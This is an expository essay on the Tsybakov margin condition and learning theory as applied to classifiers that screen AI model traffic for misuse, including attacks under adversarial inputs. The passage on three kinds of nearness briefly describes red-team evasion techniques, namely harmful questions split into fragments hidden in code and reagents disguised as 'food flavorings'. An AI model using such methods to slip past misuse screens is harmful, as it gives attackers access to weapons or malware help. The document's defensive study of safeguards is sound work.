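# The Tsybakov margin condition and misuse-screening classifiers under adversarial inputs

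## Screening for misuse and the three meanings of "near the boundary"

The Tsybakov margin condition, an assumption in statistical learning theory, limits the proportion of cases that are almost equally likely to belong to either of two classes. When such cases are rare, the gap in error between a classifier trained on n labelled examples and the best possible classifier can shrink at a rate near 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n.

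Companies that offer large AI models use classifiers to separate harmless requests, which are the majority, from the few that would help someone write malware or make a weapon. Some users write their requests to get past the classifier, which violates the theory's assumption that training examples and future inputs come from one fixed distribution. Whether a misuse screen can still rely on the margin condition depends largely on what "near the boundary" means, because people use the phrase in several ways.

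### What a screening classifier does

A screening classifier is a model that reads a request, a reply or both and decides whether to block or escalate it as misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists monitoring as one of five safeguard practices now in use, along with others such as filtering the training data and controlling who gets access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a developer can build a monitor by prompting an ordinary language model to act as a classifier, training a model for the job, or fitting a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. Such classifiers can output a number instead of a yes or no, and the developer then picks the cut-off.

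Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example. In the first version, as *Exstill* (2026) summarises it, one classifier screened the input and another scored the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), stopping generation when the score crossed a threshold. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor in which a probe that takes little compute screens everything and sends whatever it flags to a stronger classifier. In a month of real traffic, that system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

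Developers care about the false-alarm rate because it often decides where the cut-off goes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that produces a harm score between 0 and 1 after every token of a session. They set the cut-off so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but benign validation sessions. At that cut-off, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in held-out test sessions. They started from false alarms because a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable.

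### Harm probability, threshold and risk

The theory uses the harm probability η(x), which is different from the score. It is the probability that an input x is truly harmful, given all the information available to the classifier. It often lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the same words can come from a security tester or an extortionist. In its 2026 description of the cyber safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic puts exploit development and privilege escalation in a category it calls high-risk dual use. Professionals do this work every day, and whether it is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier that receives only the text has no access to the authorisation, and more training data will not change that.

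The table borrows Anthropic's four categories. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Request | Number per 100,000 | η(x) | Best decision if both errors cost the same | Errors that remain | Best decision if a miss is 999 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a web form (benign) | 90,000 | 0.0001 | allow | 9 | allow |
| Scan a public server (low-risk dual use) | 8,000 | 0.02 | allow | 160 | block |
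| Write an exploit for a known flaw (high-risk dual use) | 1,900 | 0.4 | allow | 760 | block |
| Build ransomware (prohibited) | 100 | 0.99 | block | 1 | block |

When false positives and false negatives count equally, the best possible rule is the Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier answer for each type of request. It still makes 930 errors per 100,000 requests. This error rate of 0.93% is the Bayes risk, and no screen using the same information about the requests can have a lower one.

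Excess risk is the error a real classifier adds to that of the Bayes classifier. Suppose a screen agrees with the Bayes classifier except that it blocks the exploit requests. It makes 1,140 errors on them instead of 760, so its excess risk is 380 per 100,000. If it instead let only the ransomware requests through, it would make 99 errors on them instead of 1, an excess of 98. Per request, the second mistake adds nearly five times as much excess risk (0.98 against 0.2). In *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, Tsybakov (2004) writes excess risk in general as the average of |2η(x) − 1| over all inputs, counting it as zero where the classifier and the Bayes classifier agree. Disagreements where η(x) is close to 1/2 therefore add almost nothing. They are also the hardest to remove by learning, since the labels there are close to coin flips.

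For misuse, equal costs are a strange assumption. Let a false block cost a and a miss cost b. Blocking x has an expected cost of a·(1 − η(x)), and allowing it has an expected cost of b·η(x). Blocking is the better choice when

η(x) ≥ a / (a + b) = c.

That ratio is the threshold c. If a miss and a false block are equally bad, c is 1/2. If a miss is 999 times worse, c is 1/1000, and the Bayes classifier blocks anything with at least one chance in a thousand of being harmful.

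In the invented table, this rule blocks 10,000 requests in every 100,000, and 8,981 of those are harmless. Despite these false blocks, its total loss under the new weights is about 18,000 units, counting a false block as one unit, compared with about 928,000 for the rule that was best when both errors were weighted equally. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. When it redeployed Fable 5, it explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign. The system card for the later Fable 5.1 describes a wider "safety margin" adopted because of that model's greater cyber capabilities.

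### The margin condition

Draw a request X at random from the traffic. The margin condition with exponent α holds if there is a constant C such that

P( |η(X) − c| ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

Under this condition, the share of requests whose harm probability lies within t of the threshold shrinks at least as fast as t^α as t gets small. A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. With C = 1, the share within 0.01 of the threshold is at most 10% if α is 1/2, 1% if α is 1, and 0.01% if α is 2.

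At α = 0 the right-hand side does not depend on t, and any distribution satisfies the condition with C = 1. Audibert and Tsybakov, in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, call this case trivial and include it only for notational convenience. Their condition excludes exact ties, where η(X) equals the threshold and both decisions are equally good. Tsybakov treats α = 1 as a typical intermediate case. For inputs on a line with a bounded density, it corresponds to η crossing the threshold at a steady slope. A small α corresponds to η staying near the threshold over a long stretch, and a very large α to η jumping suddenly across it.

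The Massart condition is the extreme case, requiring some fixed h > 0 such that |η(x) − c| ≥ h for every input, so that no input falls in the band around the threshold. Yan's lecture notes, *Fast rate under margin condition*, place it between the noiseless case, in which η is always 0 or 1, and the Tsybakov condition, and call it still somewhat strong. The invented table satisfies it with h = 0.1 when c is 1/2, but so does any finite list of harm probabilities, for some h, if none of them equals c. Real requests also have harm probabilities between those in the table.

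*Smooth Discrimination Analysis* (Mammen and Tsybakov, 1999) introduced the condition as a limit on how often two probability densities come close to each other, and showed that excess risk can then shrink faster than 1/√n. Tsybakov's 2004 paper restated the condition in terms of η and constructed classifiers that reach the fast rates without knowing the exponent in advance. The condition appealed partly because it was realistic; *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?* says that noise-free data almost never occur in practice and presents Tsybakov's condition as covering cases between noise-free and noisy distributions.

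The notation differs in the original papers. Tsybakov also works with κ = (1 + α)/α, and Yan's main definition uses an exponent between 0 and 1 that equals 1/κ. When α = 1, κ is 2 and Yan's exponent is 1/2.

A more serious difference is that all these papers put the threshold at 1/2. The definition still works when c replaces 1/2, and the excess loss from a wrong decision on x becomes (a + b)·|η(x) − c|, as before. But a very low threshold can force the constant C to be large. Every request the Bayes classifier allows has a harm probability between 0 and c, so it lies within c of the threshold. With c = 0.001 and 90% of traffic allowed, as in the table, at least 90% of requests lie within 0.001 of the threshold. For α = 1, C must then be at least 900, and a bound of 900·t restricts nothing until t falls below about 0.0011. The exploit requests, which were the most ambiguous row at c = 1/2,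 are now easy to classify, and the hard part is telling whether an ordinary debugging request has a one in ten thousand or a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. A screen built to accept many false alarms in order to avoid misses can therefore satisfy the condition with a constant so large that the condition is nearly useless.

### Three kinds of nearness

An input can be near the boundary because its harm probability η is near c. This kind of nearness is ambiguity, and it is the only kind the margin condition concerns. Ambiguity depends on the request and the information available about it, so more information can remove it, but a better model with the same information cannot. For example, Anthropic found that attackers got its model to write about dangerous reagents under the name "food flavorings". If the classifier sees only the reply, a text about food flavorings may well be innocent.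 Seeing the request that set up the code changes η and leaves little doubt, even though the words of the reply are the same.

An input can also be near the boundary because a small change would move it into the other class. A request for a script that wipes the disks on "my test machine" differs by two or three words from one for "my old employer's machine", but the first is very probably fine and the second very probably is not. Neither request is ambiguous, at least when c is 1/2.

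This kind of nearness is easily confused with ambiguity because the two coincide when η changes gradually from place to place. Mammen and Tsybakov offer one interpretation of their condition in which the gap between the two densities depends on a power of the Euclidean distance to the boundary. But η need not change gradually across text. In the case Tsybakov identifies as best for learning, η jumps at the boundary, so clearly harmless inputs sit right beside clearly harmful ones. A stream of requests could therefore satisfy even the Massart condition while every harmful request in it was one word away from a harmless one.

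The third meaning is that the classifier's score is near its cut-off, which depends on the model and its training. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation, using the same passages and labels and allowing each a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%, so at least a fifth of the harmful passages must have scored above the probe's cut-off but below the text monitor's.

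A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, which invites people to read it as η. Usually they shouldn't. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign passages equal total weight in training, which is a sensible way to stop the benign majority from swamping the rest. But suppose that one passage in a thousand is harmful in live traffic. Then even a perfectly fitted score of this kind would stand at 0.5 for a passage whose harm probability is 0.001, and at 0.9 for one whose harm probability is still below 1%. (These figures follow from Bayes' rule and do not come from the paper.)

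Suppose a classifier estimates η by some η̂ and blocks a request when η̂ is at least 1/2. An inequality in Audibert and Tsybakov's proof shows that this classifier can disagree with the Bayes classifier at x only if its estimation error |η̂(x) − η(x)| is at least |η(x) − 1/2|. A tiny error is enough on an ambiguous input, but on a request with η(x) = 1 the estimate has to be off by at least 1/2. The margin condition limits how many inputs are ambiguous. It does not limit the size of the error on any particular request, and attackers look for large errors on clear cases.

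In Anthropic's red-teaming, some attackers split a harmful question into fragments, scattered them through a codebase as function return values, and told the model to assemble the question and answer it. Anyone who assembles the fragments knows what the user is asking, so η is 1 or very close to it, however harmless each fragment looks. If a classifier with a cut-off of 0.50 gave this request a score of 0.49, the request would be right at the boundary by score, but a count of ambiguous inputs would leave it out because its harm probability is at or near the maximum.

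The word "margin" causes similar trouble. Anthropic's safety margin is a band of requests that its classifiers block out of caution. The company can widen this band, which changes which requests get through but does not change α. In 2004, Tsybakov similarly distinguished his assumption, a condition on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, from the "data-dependent notions of margin" then common in machine learning.

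### What it would mean for the condition to hold

A claim that a screen satisfies the margin condition concerns both the labels and the mix of inputs, because the condition applies to their joint distribution.

The labels depend on a policy that can change. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier to exempt benign uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. If the new rules reverse the verdict on a request, its η changes even though its text is the same. Clearer rules may well leave fewer requests in doubt.

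The mix of traffic matters in two ways. If exploit requests grew from 1.9% of the traffic in the table to 50%, with every harm probability unchanged, the share of requests with a harm probability within 0.1 of 0.5 would also grow from 1.9% to 50%. The harm probabilities would probably change too, because η for a given text depends on who tends to send it. If criminals began sending the debugging request in large numbers, its harm probability would rise even though its text had not changed.

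Nobody can therefore check the condition by looking at labels alone, and a tidy set of labels can mislead. Alfano and colleagues had a language model work through a fixed series of policy questions about each passage. When unsure, the model could follow both branches, and a passage got a label only if all the remaining outcomes agreed. The other passages stayed in the training data as unlabelled context. This is a reasonable way to avoid teaching a probe from doubtful examples, but it also excludes from the labelled set the passages most likely to lie near the threshold. A test of the margin condition on the labelled passages would therefore come out favourably almost regardless of the live traffic.

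## What the condition gives when nobody manipulates the data

Suppose that people don't change their requests in response to the screen, so training examples and future requests come from the same fixed distribution. Suppose also that a miss and a false block are equally bad, so c = 1/2. A developer picks n requests at random, labels them, and chooses the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them from a set of candidates. This method is called empirical risk minimisation.

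Vapnik and Chervonenkis distinguished two cases in a 1974 book, according to *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015). If one of the candidate classifiers never errs, the excess risk shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If none of them is perfect, the best guarantee that holds for every distribution is 1/√n. A screen with no information about who is asking will never be perfect, so this result seems to limit it to the slower rate.

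The margin condition allows faster learning because ambiguous inputs slow learning much more than label errors do. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) gives an example in which η takes only two values. If those values are 1/4 and 3/4, a quarter of all labels differ from the more likely label, so the Bayes risk is 25%. The excess risk still shrinks about as fast as it would with perfect labels.

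### From few ambiguous inputs to a fast rate

Let ε be the excess risk of a classifier, and let D be the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the Bayes classifier. As explained in the previous section, ε is the average of |2η − 1| over all inputs, with |2η − 1| replaced by zero where the two classifiers agree.

A classifier could in principle disagree with the Bayes classifier on many inputs at almost no cost, provided that all of those inputs were ambiguous. Under the margin condition there are too few ambiguous inputs for that. At most C·t^α of all inputs lie within t of 1/2, so disputed inputs with a total share of at least D − C·t^α lie further away, and each of them contributes at least 2t to the average:

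ε ≥ 2t·(D − C·t^α).

Choosing t so that C·t^α equals D/2, and rearranging, gives

D ≤ (2C)^(1/(1+α)) · ε^(α/(1+α)).

With C = 1 and α = 1, a classifier with an excess risk of 0.001 can disagree with the Bayes classifier on at most 4.5% of inputs. In *Beyond Tsybakov*, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove the same inequality using an integral instead of a single cut at t, which lowers the bound to 3.2%. When α = 0, the inequality allows the two classifiers to disagree on every input.

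The ratio θ = α/(1+α) is the exponent in Yan's definition, though some papers call this ratio α. θ is 0 when α is 0 and rises to 1 under the Massart condition.

To compare the classifier with the Bayes classifier, we score each training example +1 if only the classifier gets it wrong, −1 if only the Bayes classifier does, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is ε. The score is 0 wherever the two classifiers agree, so its variance is at most D, and the average over n examples typically differs from ε by no more than about √(D/n).

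The developer prefers the worse classifier only if chance hides the whole difference ε. For a single classifier, that is plausible only while ε is at most about √(D/n). A large set of candidates gives chance more opportunities, and the usual measure of how many is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in all 2^d possible ways. For linear classifiers on k features, d is k + 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chosen classifier then satisfies

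ε ≤ √(d·D/n).

Putting in the bound on D gives ε ≤ √(d/n)·ε^(θ/2), and solving for ε gives

ε ≤ (d/n)^(1/(2−θ)) = (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The speed comes from a feedback loop. A better classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on fewer inputs, so the comparison between them is less noisy and an even better classifier is easier to find. Arlot and Bartlett (2011) describe the same chain in terms of κ = 1/θ in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*. They also point out that empirical risk minimisation adapts to the margin condition, so the developer does not need to know α to benefit.

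### How many labels the rate saves

The table takes d = 100 and drops all constants and logarithms, so only the comparisons between rows mean much.

| α | Excess risk | Labels for an excess risk of 0.001 | Excess risk with 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (d/n)^(1/2) | 100 million | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | (d/n)^(3/5) | 10 million | 0.004 |
| 1 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 3.2 million | 0.002 |
| 2 | (d/n)^(3/4) | 1 million | 0.001 |
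| Massart | d/n | 100,000 | 0.0001 |

Raising α from 0 to 1/2 reduces the number of labels needed by 90 million, more than all further increases combined.

The last row assumes that every harm probability is far from 1/2. Massart and Nédélec show that the excess risk is of order d/(n·h), where h is the smallest value of |2η − 1|, twice the distance of the harm probability η from 1/2. If the closest harm probability is 0.1 away from 1/2, h is 0.2 and the number of labels needed rises from 100,000 to 500,000. The condition no longer helps once h falls below √(d/n), which is 0.01 with a million labels.

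A VC dimension of 100 is also small. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations has d = 4,001, which multiplies every label count in the table by about 40. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier has billions of adjustable weights, and its VC dimension almost certainly exceeds any number of labels a developer could collect. The bound is then larger than 1 and therefore uninformative. Such models often learn well anyway, for reasons this theory doesn't cover.

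Massart and Nédélec's upper bound under the Massart condition contains a factor of 1 + log(n·h²/d) that their general lower bound lacks. They proved that this factor cannot be removed for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) shows that for some sets of candidate classifiers the factor disappears when the labels contain no noise.

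For the Tsybakov condition itself, with α positive and finite, it was an open question for twenty years whether the logarithm could be removed, until Hanneke, Wang and Xu proved that it can in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (August 2026). Their algorithm looks for pairs of candidate classifiers that both do well but disagree on many inputs. Two good classifiers can disagree that much only where the labels are very noisy, so the algorithm sets those inputs aside as a separate region and repeats the search. In the end it picks a candidate that does well enough in every region.

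This result shows what is possible, but a developer gains little from it. At α = 1 and a target of 0.001, the logarithm accounted for a factor of about 3.5 in the number of labels. The new algorithm needs α as an input, whereas minimising training errors does not. It also needs an enormous sample, because a lemma in the proof requires n to be of order 12^24·d when α is 1, which is nearly 10^26 labels for each unit of d.

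### The best rule has to be among the candidates

The derivation treated the Bayes classifier as one of the candidates the developer could choose. Arlot and Bartlett call it a strong assumption that the developer knows a set of candidates containing the Bayes classifier. For a linear probe, the assumption holds only if a flat surface in activation space separates the requests to block from the requests to allow exactly where the harm probability crosses 1/2, which is very unlikely.

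One problem without the assumption is that the best candidate has excess risk of its own, which no number of labels removes. In one of Arlot and Bartlett's bounds, the excess risk is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks at the fast rate. If the best available probe is 0.01 worse than the Bayes classifier, this bound never falls below 0.02.

The other problem is that the feedback loop can break when two probes tie for best but err on different requests. Training can narrow the choice to these two, but they still disagree on a fixed share of inputs, so comparing them stays as noisy as before. A margin condition on η does not prevent such ties, so much of the literature assumes the disagreement bound directly, with the best candidate in place of the Bayes classifier. Van Erven and colleagues describe this assumption, the Bernstein condition, as a generalisation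 of Tsybakov's.

Mohri and Zhong weaken the condition in another direction. Tsybakov's version counts every ambiguous input, including those that all the candidates classify correctly. Theirs requires, for each candidate separately, that

P( 0 < μ(X) ≤ t ) ≤ B·t^α for every t > 0,

where μ(x) is |2η(x) − 1| if the candidate disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x, and 0 if it agrees. Tsybakov's condition implies this one, and the disagreement bound follows from either.

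To show that the new condition can hold where the old one fails, they let η move away from 1/2 so slowly that Tsybakov's condition fails for a given exponent, and then take a set of candidates whose only member is the Bayes classifier. This proves the point but leaves nothing to learn. A more useful case would be a screen whose ambiguous requests all concern one subject on which every candidate already makes the better decision. But the candidates would have to be few and well chosen. If the set is so rich that one candidate gets every ambiguous input wrong, the two conditions are the same, apart from inputs where η is exactly 1/2. The weaker condition therefore helps most with small sets of candidates, which are also the least likely to contain the Bayes classifier.

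### Estimating the harm probability first

A developer can also use a plug-in classifier, which estimates η and blocks a request when the estimate is at least 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov showed that plug-in classifiers, which many statisticians had considered inferior, can achieve fast learning rates, sometimes faster than 1/n.

The argument builds on the inequality from the previous section. If the estimate is never off by more than δ, only inputs within δ of the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it. Their share is at most C·δ^α and each contributes at most 2δ, so the excess risk is at most 2C·δ^(1+α). With C = 1, an estimate that is accurate to 0.05 everywhere gives an excess risk of at most 0.005 if α is 1, and 0.00025 if α is 2.

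How quickly δ shrinks depends on the number k of input dimensions and on the smoothness β of η, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. Audibert and Tsybakov obtain an excess risk of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+k)),

which beats 1/√n only if αβ > k/2. With ten dimensions, two derivatives and α = 1, the rate is n^(−2/7), slower than the ordinary slow rate. A classifier that represents each request by 1,000 numbers would need, at α = 1, a harm probability with more than 500 derivatives. Unless requests really vary along only a few directions, this theorem offers a text classifier very little.

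The theorem also assumes that the density of traffic stays above some minimum wherever there is any traffic, but real traffic has a long tail of rare requests. When Audibert and Tsybakov drop the assumption, the best possible rate falls to n^(−(1+α)β/((2+α)β+k)), which is never faster than 1/n. With k = 10, β = 2 and α = 5, the rate falls from n^(−6/7) to n^(−1/2).

Rates faster than 1/n require (α − 1)β > k, which holds only in unusual cases. In Audibert and Tsybakov's example, inputs fill a ball, and η equals 1/2 at the centre and decreases in every direction, so the best decision is the same for almost every input. They prove that, for smooth η, such rates are impossible if η crosses 1/2 in the interior of the region where inputs fall. A screen is used because some requests should pass and others should not, so it can achieve these rates only if it receives no requests where η crosses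 1/2.

If no request has a harm probability within some fixed distance of 1/2, the excess risk of a plug-in classifier can shrink exponentially in n. This is the most favourable result in the theory, and it depends on nobody sending requests in that range.

### What failure costs

Every distribution satisfies the condition at α = 0, so in practice the condition "fails" when α is close to 0 or C is huge. The developer then has the slow rate. Lecué (2007), in *Simultaneous Adaptation to the Margin and to Complexity in Classification*, notes that no faster rate is available without some assumption on the distribution. Learning still works, because the bound of order √(d/n) holds for any η as long as the Bayes classifier is among the candidates. In the table, this bound gives an excess risk of 0.01 for a million labels.

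The slow rate is a guarantee for the worst distribution, and Massart and Nédélec observe that the worst distributions are those in which η may come arbitrarily close to 1/2. A particular stream of traffic can allow a faster rate, even if many of its requests are ambiguous.

A developer who chooses which requests to label has more to lose. In active learning, an algorithm looks at a large pool of unlabelled inputs and asks for labels only where they would be informative. This matters for misuse screening because expert labels on, say, virology questions are expensive and unlabelled requests are plentiful. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, worked out how many labels the best such algorithm needs in the worst case. For α between 0 and 1 the number is, up to logarithms,

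d·ε^(−(2−2θ)) = d·ε^(−2/(1+α)).

Random labelling needs d·ε^(−(2−θ)) labels, so active learning reduces the number by a factor of ε^(−θ). With a target of 0.001 and α = 1/2, it cuts 10 million labels to 1 million. At α = 0.1 it does not quite halve the number, and as α approaches 0 the reduction disappears. Choosing which inputs to label helps if the algorithm can concentrate on a small disputed region, but when ambiguous inputs are common, that region is most of the traffic. The labels there are also nearly random. Hanneke and Yang's algorithm estimates how noisy the labels are at each point so that it does not waste labels on the noisiest points.

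Above α = 1, the number of labels active learning needs depends on the star number. This is the largest number of inputs for which, starting from some one candidate classifier, you can flip the answer on any single input by switching to another candidate, without changing the answers on the rest. The star number is 2 for a simple cut-off on one score and infinite for linear classifiers on two or more features. When it is infinite, active learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, even if the labels are very clean. A linear probe therefore cannot get the largest savings however favourable the data, although active learning still needs fewer labels than labelling randomly chosen inputs at every α strictly between 0 and infinity.

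Failure also weakens the link between the loss that training reduces and the errors that the developer cares about. Minimising the number of errors directly is intractable for many sets of candidates, so developers minimise a smoother quantity, such as cross-entropy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, derived bounds that convert excess training loss into excess classification error, including under Tsybakov's condition. For cross-entropy, as Mohri and Zhong restate the result, the excess error is at most of order

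(excess training loss)^(1/(2−θ)).

If training gets within 0.0001 of the lowest possible cross-entropy, then, ignoring constants, the excess error is at most about 0.0001 under the Massart condition, 0.002 at α = 1 and 0.01 at α = 0. These bounds again assume that the candidates include the best rule. Attackers further weaken the link between cross-entropy and error, as the next section explains.

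The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, avoids this problem. Lecué cites a proof that the excess error never exceeds the excess hinge loss, even without a margin condition. But the Bayes decision itself minimises the hinge loss, so a classifier trained this way gives no estimate of η, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to move the threshold later.

### When a miss is much worse than a false block

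All of this puts the threshold at 1/2, which is rarely where a misuse screen wants it. At a very low threshold, as the previous section showed, the condition can become nearly useless. Repeating the derivation with unequal costs shows that the trouble comes largely from measuring distance the wrong way. (The calculations from here to the end of the section extend the published argument and do not come from a paper.)

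Scale the costs so that a false block costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which leaves the threshold at c. Take an input on which a classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree. If the input is harmful, which has probability η, their losses differ by 1 − c in one direction. If it is harmless, they differ by c in the other. The average difference is |η − c|, which is the signal that training has to detect. The average squared difference measures the noise, and the ratio of noise to signal is

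[η(1 − c)² + (1 − η)c²] / |η − c|.

At c = 1/2 the ratio is 1/(4·|η − 1/2|), so how hard an input is depends on its absolute distance from the threshold, as in Tsybakov's condition. When c is small and η is of similar size, the numerator is close to η and the ratio is close to η/|η − c|, so difficulty depends on the relative distance |η/c − 1|. With c = 0.001, the ratio is about 2 for a request whose harm probability is 0.002, and about 11 for one at 0.0011. Only the second is hard, although both are within 0.001 of the threshold.

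The natural condition for small thresholds is therefore that the share of inputs with |η/c − 1| ≤ t is at most C·t^α. In the previous section's invented table of requests, the row closest to the threshold is the debugging request, whose harm probability of 0.0001 is at a relative distance of 0.9. By this measure, the table satisfies even a Massart condition with a wide gap.

There is a price, however. Count the excess loss in false blocks per request, so that a miss at c = 0.001 counts as 999. The derivation then gives

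excess loss ≤ (d/(c·n))^((1+α)/(2+α)),

again without constants and logarithms. The sample size n has turned into c·n. Close to the threshold only about one request in 1/c is harmful, and telling a rate of one in a thousand from one in two thousand means counting those rare cases. With d = 100, α = 1 and a target of 0.01, a threshold near 1/2 needs about 100,000 labels and a threshold of 0.001 needs about 100 million.

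No developer labels 100 million random requests by hand. Instead, developers usually add harmful examples from other sources, such as red-teaming or model-generated text, and correct for their extra weight. This works to the extent that the added examples resemble the harmful requests in real traffic. The fast rate applies to random samples of that traffic and does not account for differences between the added examples and real harmful requests.

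### A fixed false-alarm budget

Instead of stating a cost ratio, many developers cap the false-alarm rate, as Alfano and colleagues did. Minimising misses under such a cap is called Neyman-Pearson classification. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule is to block the requests with the highest harm probabilities until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap.

The best rule therefore still blocks when η(x) ≥ c (with a random choice at exact ties if necessary), but the budget and the traffic now determine c. They also determine how much worse a miss is counted than a false block, even if the developer never considered this. If the budget runs out at a harm probability of 0.02, the developer is treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false block.

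Because the developer has to estimate the cut-off from data, the standard theory sets both an upper and a lower limit on the share of harmless requests near it. The upper limit is needed for the same reason as before. The lower limit, called a detection condition in the literature, is needed because if hardly any harmless requests lie near the cut-off, a tiny error in the estimated false-alarm rate corresponds to a large shift in the cut-off. A limit on ambiguous inputs around the right cut-off then does little to restrict those around the wrong one. An empty band around the cut-off, which is ideal when both kinds of error count equally, violates the lower limit. This may do little harm in practice, since moving a cut-off through an empty band changes no decisions, but the usual proof no longer applies.

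A small budget is also hard to check. Suppose the limit is 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, and the developer has 10,000 harmless requests for setting the cut-off. A cut-off that exactly meets the limit flags five of them on average. But the number varies by chance, and a developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit can accept only a cut-off that flags at most one. The screen then misses harmful requests that it could have blocked within the budget. A larger α does not help, because the uncertainty comes from counting so few false alarms. Only more harmless examples reduce it, and the error in the estimated rate shrinks as one over the square root of their number.

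## Attackers who can change an input only slightly

Much of the theory about attacks on classifiers grew out of work on images, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. In the standard model, the attacker may replace an input x with any x′ within a distance r, called the attack radius, and the true label stays the same. The classifier errs on x if it misclassifies at least one permitted replacement. Its attacked error is the share of inputs on which it errs in this way. When r = 0, this is the ordinary error.

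Small changes to an input can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) compares two results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A good classifier labels more than 99% of them correctly when there is no attacker. When an attacker could shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range, a classifier built to resist such attacks labelled 71% correctly.

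In this model, the training data are clean, and the attacker changes only inputs that arrive later. A developer could find that the margin condition holds on the clean data, but the classifier will have to work on inputs the attacker has changed.

### The distribution after the attack

Without an attacker, the best decision on x depends only on η(x), so we can find the Bayes classifier one input at a time. An attacker makes this impossible, because the error at x depends on the classifier's outputs everywhere within r of x.

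Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, avoids this problem with a duality theorem from earlier work. Suppose the attacker goes first and moves each input, harmful or harmless, by at most r, producing a new distribution. The developer sees that distribution and uses its Bayes classifier, so the attacker chooses the moves that maximize the Bayes risk.

In reality the developer goes first, and the attacker responds to a finished classifier. Going second can't hurt the attacker, so the lowest attacked error any classifier can reach is at least as high as the Bayes risk in the imagined game, where the attacker commits first. By the theorem, the two are equal if the attacker commits to the best possible plan.

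That plan produces the optimal-attack distribution, in which η*(x) is the probability that an input that has ended up at x is harmful. Any classifier with the lowest attacked error is a Bayes classifier for this distribution. Frank's bounds replace the ordinary theory's share of inputs with η near 1/2 with the share with η* near 1/2. So the relevant margin condition is the one on the optimal-attack distribution, and a sample of clean data does not directly show whether it holds.

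### Why the condition can fail after an attack

A margin condition on η does not automatically carry over to η*, even in its strongest form. In an example from Frank's 2024 paper, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and η is 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. Every harm probability is 1/4 away from the threshold, so the Massart condition holds. Frank shows that it fails on the optimal-attack distribution for every r above zero.

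The trouble is that the two sides touch. Harmful inputs just to the right of zero can move left, and harmless inputs just to the left can move right. For r up to 1/3, an optimal attack mixes the two classes in exactly equal proportions between −r and r, and a share of 3r/2 of all inputs ends up there. At r = 0.1, 15% of inputs are exact ties, and the lowest possible attacked error is 32.5%, compared with a Bayes risk of 25%. (These figures are a calculation from Frank's example and do not appear in the paper.)

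The requests to wipe "my test machine" and "my old employer's machine" touch in the same way.

The condition holds under attack when a wide enough gap separates the classes. Frank uses the same two harm probabilities but places no inputs between −δ and δ. If r is at most δ, a classifier with its boundary at zero gives every input the same answer before and after any permitted move. The attacker therefore cannot increase the classifier's error, the original distribution is itself an optimal-attack distribution, and every η* is still 1/4 away from the threshold. If the labels are also free of noise, the attacked error is zero. The gap must be at least 2r wide because inputs on both sides can move.

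Beyond the noise-free case, nobody knows in general which conditions on the clean data guarantee the Massart condition after an attack, and Frank lists this as an open question. Her example with a gap depends on where the inputs lie, which the margin condition on η does not restrict.

### Overlapping classes: a worked example

When classes overlap, as real ones usually do, an attack can make the margin condition useless without changing its exponent α. Suppose a screen classifies each input by a single number. This number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 for harmless inputs and mean 1 for harmful ones. If the two classes are equally common, the best cut-off is 0.5.

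Frank proves that in this kind of example an optimal attack moves every harmful input down by r and every harmless input up by r, which leaves the means 1 − 2r apart. The result holds while r is less than half the original distance between the means. One sentence in the paper reverses this inequality, but the proof in the appendix has it right. The numbers in the table were calculated separately, using her formula.

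| Attack radius r | Distance between means after the attack | Share of inputs with η* between 0.45 and 0.55 | Smallest constant C for α = 1 | Lowest attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 14% | 2.8 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% | 5.1 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 38% | 7.8 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 68% | 16 | 46% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 95% | 32 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | none | 50% |

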